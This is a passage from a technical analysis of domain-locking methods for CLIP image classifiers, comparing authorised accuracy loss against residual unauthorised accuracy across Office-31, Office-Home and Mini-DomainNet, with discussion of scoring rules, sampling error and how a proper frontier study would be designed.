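| Authorised in use | Excluded | Trained on this pair | Trained with clip art authorised, then switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Real-World | 86.3% / 14.3% | 85.8% / 10.8% |
| Product | Real-World | 92.0% / 15.8% | 92.3% / 11.3% |
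| Real-World | Art | 89.8% / 24.3% | 89.3% / 14.5% |
| Real-World | Product | 89.5% / 18.5% | 90.8% / 7.5% |

The switched model was the stronger lock every time, and its authorised accuracy was never more than half a point lower. This may be because a model learns to reject photographs more thoroughly when it has to accept clip art, and this rejection carries over after the switch. The boundary is much less obvious when the model trains on art and photographs together.

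Four comparisons are weak evidence, particularly as two of them use the same switched model. The scores appear to be multiples of 0.25 points, which would be consistent with 400 test pictures per domain. If the test sets are that size, sampling error could explain the two smaller differences, but probably not the reductions of 9.8 and 11.0 points. Those two reductions suggest that even the hard pairs could be locked more effectively at about the same authorised accuracy.

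### Which authorised domains lose most

CLIP learned mostly from photographs, so a lock might damage its knowledge of drawings more than its knowledge of photographs. H-NTL and SOPHON are the best methods for testing this because their losses are large enough to compare. The table gives the loss of authorised accuracy in points.

| Benchmark | Authorised domain | H-NTL | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|
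| Office-31 | Amazon | 5.20 | 4.40 |
| Office-31 | DSLR | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Office-31 | Webcam | 3.80 | 1.05 |
| Office-Home | Art | 15.40 | 12.37 |
| Office-Home | Clipart | 28.83 | 0.50 |
| Office-Home | Product | 22.10 | 3.80 |
| Office-Home | Real-World | 11.20 | 9.53 |
| Mini-DomainNet | Clipart | 25.50 | 6.17 |
| Mini-DomainNet | Painting | 18.10 | 11.17 |
| Mini-DomainNet | Real | 6.50 | 9.20 |
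| Mini-DomainNet | Sketch | 38.70 | 8.50 |

H-NTL's results fit the expectation well on Mini-DomainNet, where the method lost six times as much accuracy on sketches as on photographs. They fit less well on Office-Home, where it lost the most on clip art but lost more on product photographs than on art. The amount of training data may also matter, since H-NTL's helper network has to learn from the images and Mini-DomainNet has over three times as many photographs as pieces of clip art.

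SOPHON's results contradict the idea. It lost almost nothing on Office-Home's clip art but 9.53 points on real-world photographs, and on Mini-DomainNet it lost slightly more on photographs than on sketches. NTL, CUTI-Domain and CUPI-Domain also lost more on Mini-DomainNet's photographs than on its sketches or clip art, but the differences were about a point or less. Losses were more consistently high on paintings, which had the largest loss for five of the seven locks and tied with sketches for the largest for IP-CLIP.

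These losses are given for each authorised domain rather than each pair of domains, so they cannot show whether accuracy on photographs falls more when the lock excludes art than when it excludes clip art.

AoD-IP's tables show almost no difference in authorised accuracy between harder and easier pairs. In the four harder Office-Home tasks, which separate real-world photographs from art or product images, the models trained on those pairs lost 0.2 points of authorised accuracy on average. In the other eight tasks, they gained 0.3 points. That is a gap of about two pictures in 400. Wrongful rejections differed more, at 6.6% of authorised pictures in the four harder tasks and 3.7% in the rest. For AoD-IP, a harder pair mainly meant a weaker lock and more wrongful rejections, with little change in the number of correct answers.

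### Whether the baseline predicts a weak lock

The unlocked model's accuracy in the unauthorised domain might help an owner predict, before training, how hard that domain will be to exclude. It is easy to measure, and higher accuracy leaves more to remove. The table gives the correlation between this accuracy and residual accuracy, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would mean no such relationship.

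| Benchmark | Tasks | AoD-IP | IP-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 12 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 12 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

All four correlations are positive but weak. The highest accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in residual accuracy. With 12 independent tasks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. These tasks are not independent, because each domain appears in several of them.

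The predictor does poorly because baseline accuracy depends mostly on the unauthorised domain and very little on the authorised one. CLIP scores 90.8% on product images whether its owner tuned it on clip art or on real-world photographs. Yet with AoD-IP, accuracy on product images is 3.3% when clip art is authorised and 14.7% when photographs are. For IP-CLIP, the figures are 5.3% and 29.3%.

These results may offer slight evidence about which domains are hard to exclude in general. Averaged over the authorised domains, residual accuracy was highest on photographs for both AoD-IP and IP-CLIP on both benchmarks. Kawamura and colleagues also had the most trouble unlearning Office-Home's photographs. On Mini-DomainNet, however, CUPI-Domain left less accuracy on photographs than on any other domain.

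A more promising predictor of residual accuracy would be how well a small classifier can distinguish the two domains using CLIP's features before locking. It would measure the pair directly, and an owner with pictures from both domains could train the classifier quickly. Wang and colleagues report no such measurement, so this predictor is untested.

### Shifts that the benchmarks leave out

The domains in Office-Home and Mini-DomainNet differ mostly in picture style, and those in Office-31 differ in image source. Many owners would want to lock a model according to other differences. In medical imaging, *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) lists the scanner's manufacturer, the acquisition protocol and the patient population among the things that distinguish one hospital's data from another's. For satellite and aerial images, *A Review of Landcover Classification with Very-High Resolution Remotely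 Sensed Optical Images* (2022) describes differences between sensors, regions and atmospheric conditions, and notes that each image could count as its own domain. Seasons change gradually, so an owner who locked a model by season would have to choose where one domain ends.

Some of these shifts may be easier to lock than a change from photographs to art. A scanner could leave a consistent trace on every picture, as the two Office-31 cameras seem to. A difference in patients can be harder to lock. Suppose two hospitals use the same scanner and protocol, and the only difference is that 60% of patients are over 65 at one and 40% at the other. The total variation distance between their data is then at most 0.2, so a model with 85% accuracy at the authorised hospital must have at least 65% accuracy at the other.

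The few tests on shifts like these used older networks. One is the chest X-ray test of CUPI-Domain by Wang and colleagues. For another, Hong and colleagues used TerraInc, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in which each domain is a location. Their results for four of the locks on a VGG-13 network were:

| Lock | Authorised loss (points) | Residual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
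| NTL | 3.6 | 8.8% |
| CUTI-Domain | 5.7 | 0.8% |
| CUPI-Domain | 11.1 | 1.3% |
| H-NTL | 5.2 | 14.6% |

The unlocked network scored 93.6% at authorised locations and 14.9% elsewhere, so it had nearly failed at new locations without any lock. H-NTL lowered authorised accuracy by 5.2 points while removing almost no unauthorised accuracy. A lock would have much more unauthorised accuracy to remove from a model that transferred better between locations, as CLIP might. The published tests of IP-CLIP and AoD-IP include no hospital scans, satellite images, wildlife cameras or changes of season.

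## What the benchmarks show about the best attainable trade-off

An owner choosing a lock has to weigh authorised loss against unauthorised drop. One lock dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The frontier consists of the tested locks that no other tested lock dominates. It shows what researchers have reached so far, and the true limit may be much better. For visually distinct domains, probability theory allows a lock with almost no authorised loss and almost no residual accuracy.

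### Where the seven locks stand

The table puts the mean known-domain results from the AoD-IP paper side by side. Each cell gives authorised loss, then unauthorised drop, in points.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 2.07 / 65.00 | 0.57 / 39.79 | 1.00 / 50.48 |
| CUTI-Domain | 1.27 / 82.93 | 1.38 / 61.24 | 2.20 / 63.29 |
| CUPI-Domain | 0.90 / 83.48 | 0.75 / 63.08 | 1.40 / 64.90 |
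| H-NTL | 3.37 / 83.53 | 19.38 / 69.34 | 16.70 / 74.38 |
| SOPHON | 2.25 / 85.02 | 6.55 / 46.80 | 8.84 / 48.48 |
| IP-CLIP | 0.00 / 83.12 | 0.20 / 64.98 | 0.33 / 65.48 |
| AoD-IP | 0.00 / 88.25 | 0.13 / 74.57 | 0.26 / 69.80 |

On Office-31 and Office-Home, AoD-IP has the best trade-off, since no other lock loses less authorised accuracy or reduces unauthorised accuracy more. IP-CLIP also loses no authorised accuracy on Office-31, but it reduces unauthorised accuracy by about five points less. On Mini-DomainNet, AoD-IP and H-NTL are both on the frontier, because H-NTL reduces unauthorised accuracy more but loses much more authorised accuracy.

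Switching from AoD-IP to H-NTL on Mini-DomainNet would lower unauthorised accuracy by a further 4.6 points and authorised accuracy by a further 16.4 points, or 21.9 with the missing Sketch row included. The owner would lose roughly four or five points of authorised accuracy for each point of unauthorised accuracy removed.

A lock can therefore be on the frontier and still be of little use. A model that refuses every picture has the largest possible unauthorised drop, so only a lock that also removes all unauthorised accuracy could dominate it. It is more useful to compare locks with random refusal. If an AoD-IP model refused a random 34% of all pictures, its mean drop on Mini-DomainNet would match H-NTL's, and its authorised loss would be about 29 points. H-NTL lost 22.2 points with the Sketch row included, so it did better than random refusal, but not by much.

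When Wang and colleagues' results are taken individually rather than averaged, no lock dominates AoD-IP with any of the 11 authorised domains. AoD-IP is alone on the frontier in five of them. In the other six, at least one other lock is also on the frontier, sometimes by a very small margin. With Office-Home's art authorised, NTL lost 0.10 points of authorised accuracy and AoD-IP lost 0.12, but NTL reduced unauthorised accuracy by only 15.8 points, compared with 74.9 for AoD-IP. With Mini-DomainNet's photographs authorised, H-NTL reduced unauthorised accuracy by 0.02 points more than AoD-IP did, but it lost 6.5 points of authorised accuracy, compared with 0.23 for AoD-IP.

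Since CUPI-Domain in 2024, IP-CLIP and then AoD-IP have each improved one measure with little loss on the other, which suggests that the earlier locks were well short of the best attainable trade-off.

### Scores that combine the two accuracies

Papers usually rank locks by a single number. For known domains, Wang and colleagues use

$$W = A_a \times (\text{Drop}_u - \text{Drop}_a)$$

where A_a is the locked model's authorised accuracy, written as a fraction. Multiplying by A_a gives a score near zero to a model that fails everywhere.

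Any such score sets an exchange rate between the two accuracies. Suppose a lock has 85% authorised accuracy, no authorised loss and an unauthorised drop of 68 points. Then W = 0.85 × 68 = 57.8. If it loses one authorised point, A_a falls to 0.84 and the bracket also shrinks by one. To get W back to 57.8, the drop has to rise to 69.8. One authorised point is therefore worth about 1.8 unauthorised points. With A_a in percent, the general rate for small changes is

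$$1 + \frac{\text{Drop}_u - \text{Drop}_a}{A_a}$$

This rate depends on the lock. On Office-Home, it is about 1.9 at AoD-IP's mean values and 1.5 at NTL's. W therefore gives authorised accuracy less weight when the lock is weak, which an owner has no obvious reason to want.

In the watermark-key setting, the paper uses a second score, which needs no unlocked baseline:

$$D = A_a \times (A_a - A_u)$$

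The exchange rate is 2 − A_u/A_a, where A_u and A_a are the locked model's unauthorised and authorised accuracy, so it is almost 2 for a strong lock. AoD-IP has the highest mean D on all three benchmarks, with 69.4 on Office-31, 58.6 on Office-Home and 56.6 on Mini-DomainNet. H-NTL has a mean D of only 1.4 on Mini-DomainNet because it almost stopped working for authorised users, but it is still on the frontier there because its unauthorised accuracy is the lowest of the seven methods.

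Kawamura and colleagues rank unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of retained accuracy and forgotten-domain error. Applied to locks, with E_u as 100% minus unauthorised accuracy, it is

$$H = \frac{2 A_a E_u}{A_a + E_u}$$

Its exchange rate is (E_u/A_a)², so it gives more weight to whichever is lower. The benchmark study by Hong and colleagues uses the average of A_a and E_u, which trades them one for one.

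The next table gives three of these scores for Office-Home. The W values are the published means, and the other two scores are calculated from the mean accuracies.

| Method | Authorised loss (points) | W | Harmonic mean | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoD-IP | 0.13 | 63.47 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| IP-CLIP | 0.20 | 55.10 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| CUPI-Domain | 0.75 | 52.78 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| CUTI-Domain | 1.38 | 50.29 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
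| H-NTL | 19.38 | 33.03 | 75.2 | 76.6 |
| NTL | 0.57 | 32.76 | 68.4 | 71.2 |
| SOPHON | 6.55 | 31.77 | 70.9 | 71.7 |

All three scores rank the same four locks highest, in the same order, so the choice of score matters mainly for the other three. W rates H-NTL, NTL and SOPHON as nearly equal, but they are not interchangeable for an owner. Their authorised losses are 19.38, 0.57 and 6.55 points respectively. NTL preserves almost all of the customers' accuracy but barely locks some pairs of domains. H-NTL locks most pairs well but loses more than a fifth of the customers' correct answers.

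Even the order of H-NTL and NTL depends on how W is calculated. The published figures are averages of four values of W, one for each authorised domain, and H-NTL is slightly ahead. Calculating W once from the mean accuracies instead gives 33.2 for H-NTL and 33.4 for NTL.

H-NTL scores almost seven points higher than NTL on the harmonic mean. At NTL's values, a one-point change in authorised accuracy affects the harmonic mean about 0.45 times as much as a one-point change in unauthorised accuracy.

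An owner who has promised customers a certain accuracy would do better to set a limit on authorised loss and then choose the lock with the largest drop in unauthorised accuracy. On Office-Home, a limit of one point rules out H-NTL, SOPHON and CUTI-Domain, but not NTL or AoD-IP. If safety mattered more, the owner could instead limit residual unauthorised accuracy. A maximum of 15% would leave only AoD-IP and H-NTL. AoD-IP would be the choice under either rule.

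### How the trade-off changes within one method

The seven locks appear in the table as seven points, because Wang and colleagues report each at one setting. The exception is the small test of AoD-IP's weight λ on clip art and paintings, for which the supplement by Wang and colleagues gives these accuracies:

| λ | Clip art (authorised) | Paintings (unauthorised) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84.1% | 12.8% |
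| 0.05 | 83.9% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 84.0% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 82.8% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 12.1% |

The 93.6%, the likely misprint, may have been meant as 83.6%, which would fit the other rows.

Neither column rises or falls steadily as λ increases, whereas both should rise if a larger weight protected authorised accuracy by weakening the lock. This suggests that an owner needn't tune λ carefully, but we can learn almost nothing about the frontier from it. Measuring how much a stronger lock would reduce authorised accuracy requires a setting that strengthens the lock.

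The closest thing to a frontier for a single method comes from unlearning work by Kawamura and colleagues. Their Office-Home ablations that use per-image prompts form a curve when ordered from weakest to strongest forgetting. The table covers one forgotten domain and averages results over three training runs.

| Version | Retained accuracy | Forgotten-domain error | Retained points lost per extra point of error |
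|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image prompts only | 83.55% | 44.05% | |
| With domain classifier | 82.97% | 53.62% | 0.06 |
| With MMD | 82.41% | 59.47% | 0.10 |
| With both | 77.93% | 64.34% | 0.92 |

Retained accuracy falls very little until forgotten-domain error reaches about 59%, after which each further point of error lowers it about nine times as much. Two other changes in the same paper lead to almost the same point, just before the steeper decline. Halving the number of training pictures from art and clip art, from eight to four per class, gave 82.24% retained accuracy and 59.55% forgotten-domain error. Removing three classes from those two domains in training gave 81.81% and 58.69%. Three unrelated changes reached nearly the same trade-off, which is only weak evidence that this method has a real frontier there.

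Which version looks best depends on the score. The full method has the higher harmonic mean, at 69.96 against 68.62 for the version with MMD alone. But at W's typical rate of 1.8, moving from MMD alone to the full method loses the equivalent of 8.1 points and gains 4.9, so the simpler version would rank higher. Researchers who tune for a particular score will tend to publish the trade-off that does best on it, so differences between published results partly reflect which score each group tuned for.

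If locks on CLIP follow a similar curve, results from a single setting could be very misleading about the best attainable trade-off. H-NTL's losses might come from a setting far past the rise, and a smaller unauthorised weight might give a much better trade-off. AoD-IP might also be able to lower unauthorised accuracy by several more points with little loss of authorised accuracy.

### How much of the difference is sampling error

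Sampling error depends on the size of the test sets, which the papers from Wang and colleagues do not give. The rounding of most results suggests test sets of 80 pictures per domain on Office-31 and 400 on Office-Home. H-NTL's results fit about 96 and 384 better, and CUPI-Domain's do not clearly fit any single size, so the locks may not all have been tested on the same pictures. For Mini-DomainNet, the scores from Kawamura and colleagues fit 630 pictures per domain, or five per class, and the lock tests may have used the same number.

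If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n pictures, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 79.4% accuracy on 80 Amazon images, that is 4.5 points. For 85.5% on 400 pictures of Office-Home's art, it is 1.8 points.

Authorised loss can be more precise than either accuracy, provided the locked and unlocked models classify the same pictures. Pictures that both get right, or both get wrong, then have no effect on the difference. If the lock spoils b correct answers and corrects c wrong ones, the loss is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is roughly

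$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

None of the lock papers reports b and c, so suppose that 5% of pictures change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With 1,600 pictures across Office-Home's four domains, 80 would change, and the standard error of the mean loss would be about 0.56 points. The usual 95% margin is twice that, or about 1.1 points. On the same assumption, the margin would be about 2.9 points for Office-31 and 0.9 for Mini-DomainNet.

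The mean losses of AoD-IP, IP-CLIP, NTL and CUPI-Domain on Office-Home range from 0.13 to 0.75 points, too small to distinguish from one another or from zero with this test. AoD-IP's advantage over IP-CLIP in authorised loss is 0.07 points, about one picture in 1,600. The losses of 19.38 points for H-NTL and 6.55 for SOPHON are far too large to be sampling error.

Differences in residual accuracy are much clearer. On Office-Home, IP-CLIP leaves 17.7% and AoD-IP leaves 8.1%. This gap of 9.6 points is about eight times its standard error of about 1.2 points. On Mini-DomainNet, the gap is 4.3 points, about four times its standard error. CUPI-Domain and IP-CLIP are too close to distinguish this way on any of the three benchmarks.

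The table therefore best supports a narrower conclusion than the ranking. AoD-IP is a stronger lock than IP-CLIP, but the tests cannot distinguish the two methods' authorised losses, so AoD-IP's small lead on authorised accuracy should not count in its favour.

These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test pictures. Training the same lock again can also give a different model, and the lock papers report only one figure per task. Three AoD-IP models trained with Mini-DomainNet's paintings as the authorised domain scored 86.4%, 80.8% and 79.8% on paintings. Each had a different unauthorised domain, which may explain some of the spread, but a mean loss of 0.44 points looks uncertain when individual models differ by as much as 6.6 points.

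Wang and colleagues mark which differences from AoD-IP are statistically significant at the 5% level, but they don't say what they counted as a separate observation. If they counted each image, a significant result would show that two particular models differ, not that one training method reliably beats the other.

### What independent results add

The group that made the comparison also designed the four locks at the top of the Office-Home ranking. This makes results from other groups more valuable, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong.

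Hong and colleagues tested five of the seven locks on Office-Home with VGG-13. The simple average, calculated from their mean accuracies, is 69 for CUTI-Domain, 67 for H-NTL, 66 for NTL and 55 for CUPI-Domain. The unlocked network scores 65, so by this measure CUPI-Domain was worse than no lock. CUTI-Domain, H-NTL and NTL rank in the same order as on CLIP, which modestly supports that part of the ranking. CUPI-Domain, which ranked first of these four on CLIP, ranks last here.

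This check is limited because the researchers paired each domain only with the next one in a list and used images of 64 by 64 pixels. Their benchmark does not include IP-CLIP or AoD-IP, so the claim that AoD-IP has the best trade-off so far depends on its designers' own tests.

### What a proper frontier study would report

To measure the best attainable trade-off, researchers would train each lock at several strengths, choose the settings on separate validation pictures, and plot the loss in authorised accuracy against the residual unauthorised accuracy. They could then compare losses at fixed levels of residual accuracy, such as 20%, 10% and 5%, without a combined score. Owners could decide for themselves how much authorised accuracy to give up for a given reduction in unauthorised accuracy.

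Much of AoD-IP's trade-off curve could be measured without new training. A researcher could add a constant to the score for "unauthorised" and test the model again. A positive constant makes the model refuse more pictures of every kind, and a negative one makes it accept more. Testing 20 constants would give 20 trade-offs from one trained model.

The study should also include an unlocked model behind a small domain detector, a simple baseline that none of the lock comparisons on CLIP reports. Changing the detector's threshold would produce another trade-off curve. Someone who stole the weights could remove the detector, but ordinary accuracy tests don't measure that weakness. If AoD-IP's curve were no better than the detector's, its near-zero authorised loss would be less impressive than it appears.

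Larger test sets also matter. If 5% of answers change, detecting a half-point loss in authorised accuracy takes about 8,000 test pictures. Office-31 has only 4,652 pictures in total, too few to detect a loss this small. Mini-DomainNet has more than 140,000, enough to test each lock properly and repeat the training several times.
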